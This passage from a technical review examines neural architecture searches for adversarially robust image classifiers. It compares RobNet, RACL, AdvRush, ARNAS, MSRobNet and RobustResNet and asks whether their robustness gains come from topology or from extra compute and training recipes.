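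To find out which connections mattered, Guo and colleagues took the 300 most robust designs and the 300 least robust. They described each design by 28 yes-or-no entries, one for each operation it could contain, and fitted a linear classifier to predict which group it belonged to. The classifier labelled 98.7% of the 600 designs correctly, but these were the same designs used to fit it, and leaving out the middle 400 made the task easier. Still, a linear classifier with 28 inputs couldn't fit 600 arbitrary labels this accurately, so the two groups do differ in which operations they contain.

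Nearly all the classifier's weights were positive, which means that adding almost any operation made a design more likely to be in the robust group. Guo and colleagues therefore defined the density of a cell as

$$D=\frac{|E_{\text{connected}}|}{|E|},$$

the share of all possible connections that it uses, counting a convolution and an identity operation between the same two points separately. Density correlated strongly with robust accuracy, and they concluded that densely connected patterns make networks more robust.

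### Dense wiring or more convolutions?

Denser cells also contain more convolutions. If a design is equally likely to use any of the 28 operations, a cell with a density of 0.25 has 3.5 convolutions on average and one with a density of 0.75 has 10.5, so the second has roughly three times the weights and does roughly three times the arithmetic. Robust accuracy also rose steadily with the number of convolutions, so its correlation with density doesn't separate the effect of dense wiring from that of capacity. A supernet may make the two effects harder to separate by favouring larger candidates.

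Wiring may matter too. Identity operations add practically no parameters or computation, yet most of their 14 weights in the linear classifier must have been positive, since nearly all of its 28 weights were. Extra connections apparently helped even when they added no capacity, although the sign of a weight doesn't show how much.

Guo and colleagues came closer to separating size from architecture by sampling 100 designs in each of three groups: fewer than 7 convolutions per cell, 8 to 10, and more than 11. Robust accuracy differed clearly between the groups, as the capacity claim predicts. Within the two groups with fewer convolutions, it also rose with the share of convolutions on direct connections, which link each point in the cell to the next rather than skipping ahead. The group with the most convolutions showed no clear pattern.

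Moving a convolution from a skip connection to a direct one barely changes the number of parameters and FLOPs, so the budget experiment is better evidence for the topology claim than the density finding is, even though the number of convolutions still varied somewhat within each budget. Putting more convolutions on direct connections also tends to create longer chains of them, so depth inside the cell may explain part of the benefit.

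### How RobNet compared with hand-designed networks

For each budget, Guo and colleagues discarded cells with a density below 0.5 or too few direct convolutions. They finetuned 50 of the remaining cells and kept the most robust one, which gave them RobNet-small, RobNet-medium and RobNet-large. RobNet-large-v2 uses the same cell as RobNet-large, but repeats it more times and has more channels.

They searched differently for RobNet-free, letting each cell have its own wiring. This made the number of possible designs enormous, so they needed a way to reject bad ones with little computation. For each cell, they computed a matrix that relates its input features to its output features, once for clean images and once for attacked ones. In a sample of 50 designs, a larger distance between the two matrices in the later cells correlated with a larger gap between clean and robust accuracy. They then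 sampled 300 designs, rejected those whose average distance over the last ten cells was above 0.006, finetuned the remaining 68 and kept the most robust.

All the networks below then had the same adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Accuracy is in per cent, and the perturbation limit is 8/255.

| Network | PGD-100 | Parameters | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobNet-free | 52.57 | 5.49M | 82.79 |
| RobNet-large-v2 | 50.26 | 33.42M | 85.69 |
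| RobNet-large | 49.24 | 6.89M | 78.57 |
| RobNet-medium | 48.96 | 5.66M | 78.33 |
| RobNet-small | 48.07 | 4.41M | 78.05 |
| DenseNet-121 | 47.46 | 6.95M | 82.72 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 46.90 | 36.48M | 86.43 |

Within the RobNet family, size improves robustness only slightly. RobNet-large-v2 has almost five times as many parameters as RobNet-large, and its clean accuracy is 7.1 points higher, but its robust accuracy is only 1.0 point higher. RobNet-free has a sixth of RobNet-large-v2's parameters, yet its robust accuracy is 2.3 points higher. Both used the same training recipe, so parameter count can't explain RobNet-free's advantage.

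RobNet-free is therefore evidence that the arrangement of operations matters, but not that density is the reason, because Guo and colleagues selected it by the distance between feature matrices. They also cite DenseNet's lead over the WideResNet as support for dense connections, but that lead is 0.6 points, about the size of the sampling error, and the two networks differ in much more than density.

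RobNet-free's lead over the WideResNet also depends on the training recipe. Gowal and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on the same data, without extra images, and it reached 50.8% under attacks considerably stronger than PGD-100. A better recipe would have closed most of the nearly six-point gap, unless it also improved RobNet-free.

### Searching for smooth networks

Two later searches looked for networks whose output or loss changes slowly as the input changes. Both build on differentiable architecture search (DARTS), which puts every candidate operation on every connection and gives each a weight. Gradient descent adjusts these architecture weights along with the network's ordinary weights, and at the end only the operations with the largest architecture weights are kept.

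Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures*, limited the network's Lipschitz constant. Their method, RACL, bounds it by

$$\lambda \le C\prod_{k}\prod_{j}\sum_{i<j}\beta^{(i,j)}\sum_{o}\alpha_o^{(i,j)}\lambda_o ,$$

where $\lambda_o$ is the Lipschitz constant of operation $o$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the architecture weights of operations and connections, and the products run over cells $k$ and points $j$ inside a cell. A skip connection has a constant of 1, for example, while a convolution's constant depends on its weights. RACL treats $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as random quantities and requires the bound to stay below a target with high probability, so it avoids operations whose effect is uncertain.

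The formula is only a guide to good designs, because multiplying the constants of successive layers can greatly overestimate the true constant, and the final network learns new weights from scratch, which gives its convolutions new constants. After adversarial training, the RACL network scored 49.34% under PGD-20. PC-DARTS, which was found by searching for clean accuracy, scored 41.92% with the same 3.6 million parameters. Dong and colleagues also reported a narrow win over RobNet-medium. But their scores for the RobNets, ResNet-18 and DenseNet exactly match those of Guo and colleagues, so they apparently copied them, and their table omits RobNet-free, which Guo and colleagues had measured at 52.74% under the same attack.

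Mok, Na and colleagues (2021), in *AdvRush*, penalised curvature instead. If the gradient of the loss changes quickly near an image, a small step can raise the loss much more than the gradient at the image itself suggests. Their penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda=\big\|\nabla_x L(x+hz^*)-\nabla_x L(x)\big\|,$$

where $z^*$ is a vector of length one in the direction an FGSM attack would take and $h$ sets the distance. The justification is a theorem from earlier work, which relates the highest loss an attacker can cause to the curvature in the most curved direction. It assumes that the gradient nearly points that way and that the networks under comparison have equal clean loss.

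AdvRush needs no adversarial training during the search. The supernet trains on clean images for 50 epochs, and the penalty applies only in the next ten. After adversarial training, the chosen design scored 50.04% under AutoAttack, and Mok and colleagues reported a lead of 3.04 points over RobNet-free. They picked the other networks by parameter count, so the comparison doesn't control for FLOPs.

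Other searches measure robustness directly by attacking the candidates. *Multi-objective Search of Robust Neural Architectures against Multiple Types of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) combines clean accuracy with accuracy under four attacks that use the network's gradients and one that reuses adversarial examples made for another network. It criticises an earlier evolutionary search whose winner seemed robust without any defence, because that network had been tested only against attackers with no access to its internals.

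### ARNAS and the extra FLOPs

*Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (Ou, Feng and Sun, 2024) reports both parameters and FLOPs for its own network and the networks it is compared with. Unlike earlier searches, its method, ARNAS, allows cells near the output to have a different design from those near the input, and each update of the architecture lowers both the clean loss and the adversarial loss. The table compares the ARNAS network with seven others after adversarial training. DARTS and PDARTS come from searches for clean accuracy, and the rest from searches for robustness.

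| Network | Parameters | FLOPs | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSRNA | 2.0M | 336M | 44.87 |
| DARTS | 3.3M | 547M | 46.79 |
| PDARTS | 3.4M | 551M | 48.52 |
| RACL | 3.6M | 569M | 48.59 |
| AdvRush | 4.2M | 669M | 49.28 |
| NADAR | 4.4M | 700M | 50.44 |
| RobNet-free | 5.6M | 800M | 48.56 |
| ARNAS | 4.5M | 1,270M | 52.66 |

ARNAS and NADAR have almost the same number of parameters. ARNAS is 2.2 points more robust, but it also does 1.8 times as much computation (FLOPs). Ou and colleagues infer that parameters and FLOPs both affect robustness, and they suggest that earlier studies disagreed about the effect of size because those studies ignored FLOPs.

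The extra computation comes from the way they distribute channels. These networks have three stages, and the usual doubling of channels from one stage to the next gives widths in the ratio 1:2:4. ARNAS uses 1:2:2. On CIFAR-10, a layer uses each weight at 1,024 positions in the first stage, 256 in the second and 64 in the third. With stages of equal length, the average number of uses per weight is

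$$\frac{1\cdot1024+4\cdot256+16\cdot64}{1+4+16}\approx146 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1\cdot1024+4\cdot256+4\cdot64}{1+4+4}=256$$

for the usual ratio and for ARNAS. Dividing FLOPs by parameters in the table gives 143 to 168 for the seven rivals and 282 for ARNAS, which is close to this estimate. Ou and colleagues explain the difference by saying that parameters grow with the sum of the channel numbers and FLOPs with their product. In a convolution, however, both grow with the product. ARNAS does more work per weight because more of its weights sit in the early stages, where the image is large.

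They had fixed this ratio before the search began, so the search did not produce it. When they tested parts of the method separately, changing the ratio from 1:2:4 to 1:2:2 raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 52.36% to 55.87%. Allowing a different cell near the output had added only 0.5 points at the 1:2:4 ratio. They reported neither parameter counts nor FLOPs for these tests, so the 3.5-point gain could come from more computation or from a better distribution of channels.

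The arrangement of the cells did matter at a fixed channel ratio. When Ou and colleagues moved the second type of cell between the three stages, PGD-20 accuracy was 52.51% with it in the first stage, 50.74% in the second and 55.87% in the third. In 40 good designs from four runs of the search, the late cells mostly used dilated convolutions, whose filters sample pixels with gaps between them, while the early cells tended to use ordinary separable ones. These choices of convolution may also change the size of the network, so this too is only partial evidence that topology matters.

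Across the eight networks in the table, accuracy under AutoAttack correlates with FLOPs at 0.89 and with parameter count at 0.68. Without DSRNA and ARNAS, which use the fewest and the most FLOPs, the correlation with FLOPs drops to 0.50. Eight networks are far too few to tell which measure of size matters more, but the ranking is consistent with the searches having mainly found networks that do more computation.

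RobNet-free goes against the trend, with the second-highest FLOPs but only average robustness. Heavy computation also doesn't explain why it beat the WideResNet in the original comparison. A WideResNet uses each weight about 145 times per image, so WideResNet-28-10 needs about 5.3 billion multiply-adds. RobNet-free used less than a sixth as many parameters and multiply-adds.

### Leads that shrink in other hands

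Ou and colleagues also trained and tested networks from earlier papers, and the searched designs had smaller advantages than those papers reported. Guo and colleagues had reported that RobNet-free beat DenseNet-121 by 5.1 points under PGD-100, but Ou and colleagues found a lead of 1.2 points. AdvRush's lead over RobNet-free under AutoAttack fell from 3.0 points to 0.7. RACL's lead over DARTS under PGD-20 fell from 4.4 points to 1.7, mostly because DARTS scored 50.45% instead of 44.91%. Because these gaps changed so much when a different group trained the networks, they depend on the training recipe at least as much as on the design.

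PDARTS was found by searching for clean accuracy, not robustness, yet it scores 48.52% under AutoAttack, practically the same as RobNet-free and RACL. It has about 30% fewer FLOPs than RobNet-free and slightly fewer than RACL. On these figures, neither search for robustness did better than a good search for clean accuracy.

The FLOP counts for the hand-designed networks, which look weaker than the searched ones in this comparison, are suspicious. Ou and colleagues list ResNet-18 at 37.67 million FLOPs. A single 3×3 convolution with 64 input and output channels takes about that many multiply-adds at CIFAR-10's full resolution, and ResNet-18 has more than a dozen convolutions that each take about as many. Either their ResNet-18 shrank the images before its main layers, as the ImageNet version does, or the count belongs to a different version from the one they trained. Either way, the figures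 can't show that searched networks beat hand-designed ones at equal computation.

Weak attacks can make a network look much more robust than it is. Another searched network, ABanditNAS-10, scored 81.31% under FGSM, far above everything else that Ou and colleagues tested, but 50.51% under PGD-20 and 16.03% under AutoAttack. ARNAS had a milder version of the same problem on Tiny-ImageNet, scoring 50.00% under FGSM but 21.49% under PGD-20. A WideResNet scored higher under PGD-20, at 24.83%, so ARNAS's advantage on CIFAR-10 didn't carry over to the harder dataset.

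### Scores that need no training

Some recent searches don't train the candidates at all. They rank them with a zero-cost proxy, a score computed from a network's random starting weights. Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, describe an earlier one, CRoZe, which still has to generate adversarial examples. Their own proxy avoids this step. In simplified notation, it is

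$$R=-\exp(\bar\Theta\,t)\cdot\kappa ,$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature measure from AdvRush, $\bar\Theta$ is the average entry of the neural tangent kernel on clean images and $t$ stands for training time. A higher score, meaning one closer to zero, predicts more robustness.

The idea for $R$ comes from an upper bound on the loss on attacked images. The bound multiplies the loss before training by $\exp(-\lambda_{\min}t)$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel on attacked images. To avoid having to attack images, Feng and colleagues replace the initial loss with the curvature. They also replace $-\lambda_{\min}$ with the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel on clean images, dropping the minus sign because they observed that networks with a larger eigenvalue on clean images tend to have lower robust accuracy. They then approximate that eigenvalue by the kernel's average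 entry. After these substitutions, $R$ is no longer a bound, and its usefulness depends on how well it predicts measured robustness. There is some reason to doubt that it predicts well, because Wu, Liu and colleagues had found that kernels from attacked images predict the accuracy of adversarially trained networks better than kernels from clean images.

Feng and colleagues used the proxy to score 1,000 random designs from the DARTS search space and kept the best. This took 0.017 GPU-days, or about 25 minutes, compared with half a day for RACL. After adversarial training, the chosen network reached 49.97% accuracy under AutoAttack.

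The search didn't hold FLOPs fixed, but the new network happens to be almost the same size as PDARTS. Both have 3.4 million parameters, and the new network uses 556 million FLOPs to PDARTS's 551 million. The new network is more robust by 1.45 points, about twice the standard error of such a difference. Neither measure of size can explain that, but the training recipe might. The PDARTS scores are identical to those of Ou and colleagues, who used batches of 32 images and lowered the learning rate twice, while Feng and colleagues trained their own network with batches of 64 and lowered it once. DARTS is also nearly the same size as PDARTS and scores 1.7 points less, although both come from searches for clean accuracy, so differences this large evidently arise without a search for robustness.

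A few search studies try to compare networks that use similar amounts of computation. *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* (2024) changes the number of cells and channels in AdvRush and RACL to bring them to a comparable complexity. It also compares its networks with RobustResNets, a series of residual networks with budgets from 5 to 40 billion FLOPs, built using rules that researchers derived by systematically varying one residual design. According to *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022), the smallest RobustResNet scored 1.5 points higher than AdvRush under AutoAttack, despite having 1.7 times fewer parameters. If that advantage also holds at equal FLOPs, a few rules for depth and width can improve robustness more than an automated search over cells.

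## Comparisons at equal compute

A fair test of the topology claim compares designs within a fixed compute budget. Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2020) searched for architectures within such a budget in *Discovering Robust Convolutional Architecture at Targeted Capacity*, and later groups rearranged residual networks of a given size by hand. In the best-controlled experiments, better designs add about three percentage points of robust accuracy at equal FLOPs. The training recipe often has a larger effect, and some published advantages of one design over another shrink or even reverse when the recipe changes.

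### Why supernet scores depend on size

Every candidate in a supernet has the same number of channels, so a topology with many convolutions requires more computation than one with few. Ning and colleagues used the same kind of cell as the search that produced RobNet, and their candidates in a supernet with 44 initial channels ranged from 304 million to 1,344 million FLOPs. Extra computation usually improves robustness, so large topologies tend to get the best scores in such a supernet.

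This would be harmless if people used the winning network as it is. Usually they add channels until it reaches the size they want, and a topology with few convolutions has room for more channels within the same budget. The aim is therefore to find the topology that does best once its width fits the budget:

$$\max_{\alpha}\; r\big(\alpha, c(\alpha)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad c(\alpha)=\arg\min_{c}\,\big|C(\alpha,c)-C_T\big| .$$

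Here $\alpha$ is a topology, $c$ the number of initial channels, $C(\alpha,c)$ the resulting FLOPs, $C_T$ the target, and $r$ the score after adversarial training at that width.

Training every candidate at its own width would take far too long. Ning and colleagues instead trained eight supernets adversarially, with between 12 and 64 initial channels, for 400 passes each through 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. They could then score any topology in all eight with the shared weights, taking the average of its clean and robust accuracy. This gives eight points on a graph of score against FLOPs, through which they fitted the curve

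$$r(C)=\frac{a}{1+(C/e^{b})^{c}} ,$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are now fitted constants. With a negative $c$, the curve rises with FLOPs and levels off at $a$. Its height at $C_T$ is the topology's estimated score at the target.

They chose this formula from seven by leaving out one supernet at a time and using the others to predict how 200 random topologies would rank in the one left out. The average rank correlation was 0.92, and the fitted curves predicted each supernet's ranking better than the scores from any other single supernet did. The curves can therefore predict scores in a supernet of a different size. The test doesn't establish that they predict accuracy after separate training, because that also depends on how well shared weights rank the candidates.

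Scoring candidates with FGSM instead of PGD-7 saved time, and the two rankings correlated at 0.97 when the supernet had been trained with PGD. When FGSM was used for training as well as scoring, the correlation fell to 0.085, making the scores useless. The search that produced ABanditNAS-10 had used FGSM training for speed, which may help explain why that network did well under FGSM but badly under AutoAttack.

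### Two topologies that swap places

Ning and colleagues picked one topology for its score in the 24-channel supernet and MSRobNet-2000-P for its estimated score at 2,000 million FLOPs. The table compares the two. Each cell gives the supernet score in per cent and the FLOPs.

| Initial channels | Picked at 24 channels | MSRobNet-2000-P |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 59.4 (329M) | 57.2 (261M) |
| 44 | 62.3 (1,037M) | 62.0 (826M) |
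| 54 | 63.0 (1,539M) | 64.6 (1,228M) |
| 64 | 63.6 (2,140M) | 64.8 (1,708M) |

MSRobNet-2000-P scores 2.2 points lower than the other topology in the narrow supernet and 1.2 points higher in the wide one, although it uses about a fifth fewer FLOPs in both. The ranking also reverses at equal FLOPs. Interpolating between its scores gives MSRobNet-2000-P about 58% at 329 million FLOPs, compared with 59.4% for the other topology, and about 63.4% at 1,037 million, compared with 62.3%.

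When two topologies use equal compute, which one is more robust can depend on the compute budget. A comparison at one size therefore supports conclusions only about networks of roughly that size.

### Results at three budgets

After the search, Ning and colleagues trained each chosen network from scratch four times. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Network | Parameters | FLOPs | Clean (%) | PGD-100 (%) |
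|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSRobNet-1000 | 3.2M | 1,018M | 84.5 | 52.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2M | 1,110M | 83.9 | 51.5 |
| MSRobNet-1560 | 5.3M | 1,588M | 85.1 | 53.1 |
| RobNet-free | 5.5M | 1,560M | 82.8 | 52.6 |
| MSRobNet-2000 | 6.5M | 2,009M | 85.7 | 53.2 |
| RobNet-large | 6.9M | 2,060M | 78.6 | 49.2 |

A multiply-add counts as two operations here, so these counts are about twice those in most papers on architecture. Even half the count for ResNet-18 is about fifteen times the FLOPs that Ou and colleagues listed, so their count can't be for the same version of the network.

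At the smallest budget, the network found by the search, MSRobNet-1000, scored 0.8 points higher than ResNet-18, a hand-designed network from 2015. The four runs of MSRobNet-1000 varied by ±0.4 points, and the test set adds a sampling error of up to 0.7 points to the difference, so the two networks may be equally robust. But MSRobNet-1000 has less than a third of ResNet-18's parameters. If robustness depended mainly on parameter count, ResNet-18 should have scored much higher.

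The lead over RobNet-free is only 0.5 points. But MSRobNet-2000 beats RobNet-large by 4.0 points with almost the same number of parameters and FLOPs. On the face of it, this is strong evidence for the topology claim.

### The same networks in two papers

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Ning and colleagues apparently copied the RobNet scores in this table from Guo and colleagues instead of retraining those networks. The scores match to the last digit shown under every attack with results in both papers, even though Ning and colleagues' appendix describes one training recipe for all the networks in the final comparison. They did train the hand-designed networks themselves. The next table gives PGD-100 accuracy for networks that both groups trained. The parameter counts are identical wherever both papers give them.

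| Data | Network | Guo and colleagues | Ning and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 45.1 | 51.5 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 44.4 | 47.9 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 45.5 | 47.8 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 22.0 | 29.7 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | RobNet-free | 23.9 | 30.8 | 6.9 |

Guo and colleagues tested the same networks with the same attack as Ning and colleagues, so the differences between their results must come mostly from training. These differences are as large as most gains credited to architecture. They also vary by network, which changes the ranking. MobileNetV2 narrowly beat ResNet-18 in Guo and colleagues' experiments but lost to it by 3.7 points in Ning and colleagues'.

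Guo and colleagues trained for 200 passes through the data, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten after 100 passes and again after 150. Ning and colleagues trained for 110 passes, starting at 0.05 and making the same cuts after 100 and 105 passes. They also used label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions.

The schedule probably explains much of the gap. Adversarially trained networks tend to overfit after the learning rate drops, so their robust accuracy on new images falls as training continues. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect by testing each network with its final weights and with the weights that had done best under PGD-20. For a WideResNet with 66 million parameters, using the best weights raised AutoAttack accuracy from 46.06% to 49.18%.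 The gain was 2.6 points for VGG-11 and 3.2 for DenseNet-121, but almost nothing for a WideResNet trained with 500,000 extra images. Guo and colleagues trained for 100 passes after the first cut in the learning rate, and Ning and colleagues for ten, so Guo and colleagues' networks had more time to overfit.

Some or all of MSRobNet-2000's four-point lead over RobNet-large may come from its newer training recipe rather than its architecture. If RobNet-large had gained as much from that recipe as the three hand-designed networks did on CIFAR-10, it would have scored between 51.5% and 55.6%. MSRobNet-2000 scored 53.2%, so it could be anywhere from 1.7 points ahead to 2.4 points behind. The published figures therefore don't establish which network would be more robust with the same recipe.

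Ning and colleagues got mixed results on the datasets where they retrained a RobNet. On CIFAR-100, MSRobNet-1560 beat RobNet-free by 0.7 points at nearly the same FLOPs. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, RobNet-free won by 56.9% to 54.2%. They suspect that a topology found on CIFAR-10 suits a very different dataset less well. The effect of size also didn't carry over to SVHN or Tiny-ImageNet. MSRobNet-1000 was the most robust of the three MSRobNets on SVHN, and it beat MSRobNet-1560 on Tiny-ImageNet.

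Their appendix contains a better test of the search itself. They also searched in a single 44-channel supernet, widened the winners to the same budgets and compared them with the MSRobNets. This ordinary search reached 52.6% at 1,560 million FLOPs and 52.7% at 2,000 million, both half a point below the corresponding MSRobNet. When they divided each candidate's score by its FLOPs to penalise size, the search did slightly worse, reaching 51.6% and 52.4%. Correcting for size clearly changes which topology wins inside a supernet, but it did little to improve the final networks.

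Guo and colleagues reported that a larger RobNet, RobNet-large-v2, beat WRN-28-10 by 3.4 points under PGD-20. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* reports the opposite order after training both networks with the same TRADES recipe. RobNet-large-v2 lost by 3.1 points, and by 4.2 under AutoAttack (47.48% against 51.66%). Both networks need between 5.1 and 5.2 billion FLOPs, and their parameter counts are within 10% of each other, so a difference in size can't explain either result.

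### Shrinking the last stage

WideResNets have three stages, each with smaller feature maps than the last. Huang and colleagues took WRN-34-10, which has five blocks in every stage, and adversarially trained all 125 versions with 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks in each stage. Among networks with about 20 million parameters, accuracy under PGD-20 varied by around six points, and some of these networks scored higher than some with more than 80 million.

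Of the 125 versions, the five most robust had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had nine, seven and one blocks in its three stages, and half the parameters of the standard version, which ranked 45th. Its top rank is partly due to luck, but luck is unlikely to explain why all of the top five had a short last stage. Removing channels from the last stage worked about as well as removing blocks, but removing the whole stage lowered robust accuracy by two points.

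Huang and colleagues chose width factors of 10, 10 and 4 for the three stages, instead of 10 throughout, and then scaled all three together. Going from 1 million to 17 million parameters raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 50.9% to 55.0%. A further fourfold increase, to 68 million, added 0.4 points. The largest version, WRN-34-R, has nearly the same number of parameters as WRN-34-12 but scored 0.6 to 1.6 points higher on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack across four training methods.

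The match in parameters hides a large difference in computation. WRN-34-R has width factors of 20, 20 and 8, while WRN-34-12 has 12 throughout. Weights and multiply-adds both grow with the square of the width, so the early stages become $(20/12)^2\approx2.78$ times as large and the last one shrinks to $(8/12)^2\approx0.44$ of its size. In a standard WideResNet, the three stages hold weights in the ratio 1:4:16 and do equal amounts of computation. The totals therefore change by factors of

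$$\frac{2.78\cdot1+2.78\cdot4+0.44\cdot16}{21}\approx1.0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{2.78+2.78+0.44}{3}=2.0$$

for parameters and FLOPs. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* lists the two networks at 19.1 and 9.6 billion FLOPs, which agrees with this estimate.

At equal compute, WRN-34-R should be compared with WRN-46-14, which needs 18.6 billion FLOPs. After the same TRADES training, WRN-34-R scored 53.23% under AutoAttack, WRN-46-14 scored 52.63%, and WRN-34-12, which has a similar number of parameters to WRN-34-R, scored 51.97%. Matching FLOPs instead of parameters therefore reduces WRN-34-R's lead from 1.3 points to 0.6. On CIFAR-100, it reduces the lead from 0.8 points to zero. But WRN-34-R has only about half as many parameters as WRN-46-14, so a smaller last stage still saves memory without lowering robustness.

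Huang and colleagues made similar changes to other designs. A modified VGG-11 with 37% fewer parameters scored 0.8 points higher under AutoAttack. Their figures for DenseNet-121 and a DARTS network are less trustworthy because the modified versions have identical AutoAttack scores, to two decimal places, at both stopping points. One row is probably a copying error.

They explain the benefit of a small last stage through the Lipschitz constant. For a fully connected network with random weights, they prove an upper bound of

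$$\prod_{j=1}^{n}\big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j ,$$

where $h_j$ is the width of layer $j$ and $\sigma_j$ the spread of its weights. A similar bound holds for convolutions. Narrower layers lower the bound wherever they are, so the theorem can't explain why only the last stage should shrink. In their measurements, narrowing the first stage didn't make the whole network less steep. Narrowing the second stage did, but made it no more robust. Huang and colleagues conjecture that the last stage matters more because it is closest to the output. Their experiments support the design rule much better than their theory does.

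### Better blocks at the same size

*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* reports on more than 1,200 adversarially trained networks and studies block design separately from the network's proportions. Its cleanest experiment starts from WRN-70-16 and changes the block step by step while keeping the network's size nearly constant.

The basic block of a WideResNet has two 3×3 convolutions. A bottleneck block reduces the number of channels, applies a 3×3 convolution and then increases the number again. An aggregated convolution splits the channels into groups and processes them in parallel. A hierarchical convolution also splits the channels into groups, but passes each group's output to the next. Squeeze-and-excitation rescales each channel by a factor that depends on the whole image. Its standard form lowered robust accuracy, but it helped when the researchers added a skip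 connection around it.

| Block, each row adding to the one above | Parameters | FLOPs | PGD-20 (%) | CW-40 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 267M | 38.8B | 56.78 | 54.52 |
| Bottleneck | 265M | 39.0B | 57.49 | 55.07 |
| Aggregated convolution | 265M | 39.4B | 57.50 | 55.53 |
| Hierarchical convolution | 262M | 39.3B | 59.48 | 56.94 |
| Modified squeeze-and-excitation | 270M | 39.3B | 60.48 | 57.78 |

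The total gain under CW-40, a 40-step attack on the gaps between class scores, was 3.3 points. Repeated runs varied by at most 0.3 points, so the gain is far too large to be noise. On CIFAR-100 the gain was 2.7 points. The networks are practically equal in parameters, FLOPs and training recipe and differ only in their operations and connections, so this comparison supports the topology claim more directly than most other experiments do.

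### Depth against width at a fixed budget

To find the best proportions, the researchers summed the blocks across all stages and, separately, the width factors. They then varied the blocks' share of the combined total from 30% to almost 95%, keeping FLOPs fixed. Robust accuracy rose until the share reached about 70% and fell quickly beyond that, which gives their rule of 7:3 for depth to width. WRN-28-10 has 12 blocks and width factors that sum to 30, so its depth share is only 29%. For the same FLOPs, the rule gives 35 blocks and width factors that sum to 15. The 7:3 ratio is a rule of thumb for this way of counting, since adding blocks to width factors has no deeper meaning.

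The last stage should be small, with half as many blocks as each of the others and the smallest width factor. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' result, although the early stages are much narrower and deeper in the newer study.

RobustResNets combine these proportions with the new block. The table compares them with WideResNets at four compute budgets, with all networks trained the same way using TRADES. Each pair of scores gives the percentage accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and then CIFAR-100, averaged over three runs.

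| Budget | WideResNet | Parameters | Scores | RobustResNet | Parameters | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5B | WRN-28-10 | 37M | 51.66 / 25.26 | A1 | 19M | 54.42 / 26.75 |
| 10B | WRN-34-12 | 67M | 51.97 / 25.47 | A2 | 39M | 55.49 / 27.68 |
| 20B | WRN-46-14 | 128M | 52.63 / 26.28 | A3 | 76M | 55.84 / 28.48 |
| 40B | WRN-70-16 | 267M | 52.80 / 26.12 | A4 | 147M | 56.29 / 29.00 |

The RobustResNets and WideResNets match in FLOPs to within 2% at the smallest and largest budgets. RobustResNet-A2 uses about 12% more FLOPs than the WideResNet it is compared with, and A3 about 7% more. These differences are too small to matter, since a sevenfold increase in FLOPs improves the WideResNets by only 1.1 points on CIFAR-10. The RobustResNets score 2.8 to 3.5 points higher than the WideResNets at the same budget. The smallest RobustResNet beats WRN-70-16 by 1.6 points with less than a seventh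 of the FLOPs.

Searches for robust cells rarely compared their networks with others of equal compute, and these results provide that comparison. When enlarged to about 5 billion FLOPs, AdvRush scored 52.90% on CIFAR-10, 1.2 points above WRN-28-10, while RACL scored 51.37%, no better than WRN-28-10. On CIFAR-100, AdvRush had no lead over WRN-28-10 and RACL led by 0.4 points. A few hand-made rules did better than either search. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the searches, because they chose their cells for much smaller networks, and Ning and colleagues' results show that rankings can change with size.

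Better training improves both designs and narrows the gap between them. With a stronger training recipe and no extra images, RobustResNet-A4 reached 61.10%, while the best earlier result for WRN-70-16, from a different group, was 60.07%. The WideResNet thus gained 7.3 points from training alone, and RobustResNet-A4's lead shrank from 3.5 points to 1.0.

### The same ideas on ImageNet

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, tested similar rules on ImageNet, where most networks have four stages. They measured proportions by the average number of channels per block, leaving out the last stage:

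$$\text{width-depth ratio}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{W_i}{D_i} ,$$

with $n$ stages, $W_i$ channels in the 3×3 convolutions of stage $i$ and $D_i$ blocks. Among randomly sampled networks of about the same parameter count, the most robust had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5, whereas ResNet-50 has a ratio of 32. By the same formula, WRN-28-10 has a ratio of 60, and WideResNets that follow the 7:3 rule have ratios of about 11 or 12. So the two groups arrived at much the same proportions on different datasets.

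Peng and colleagues then improved ResNet-50 in four steps, training each version three times with a fast form of adversarial training. Under a ten-step PGD attack with a limit of 4/255, the new proportions added 3.3 points of accuracy, a better stem added 1.0, squeeze-and-excitation added 1.5, and replacing ReLU with SiLU, a smooth activation function, added 3.2. Together, the four changes raised accuracy by 9.1 points, from 30.6% to 39.7%, and increased the number of parameters by only 2%.

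With standard adversarial training, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 34.96% for ResNet-50 to 44.14% for the improved version. A WideResNet with 127 million parameters, about five times as many as the improved network, scored 42.00%. But Peng and colleagues matched parameters, not FLOPs, and several of their changes probably add computation. They reduced the last stage from three blocks to one and moved its weights to earlier stages, where each weight is used in more multiply-adds. In one stem they tried, moving the 4×4 filters one pixel at a time instead of four raised robust accuracy by 1.5 points, but it required sixteen times as many multiply-adds with the same number of weights. The improved network's gains are therefore probably somewhat larger than they would be at equal compute.

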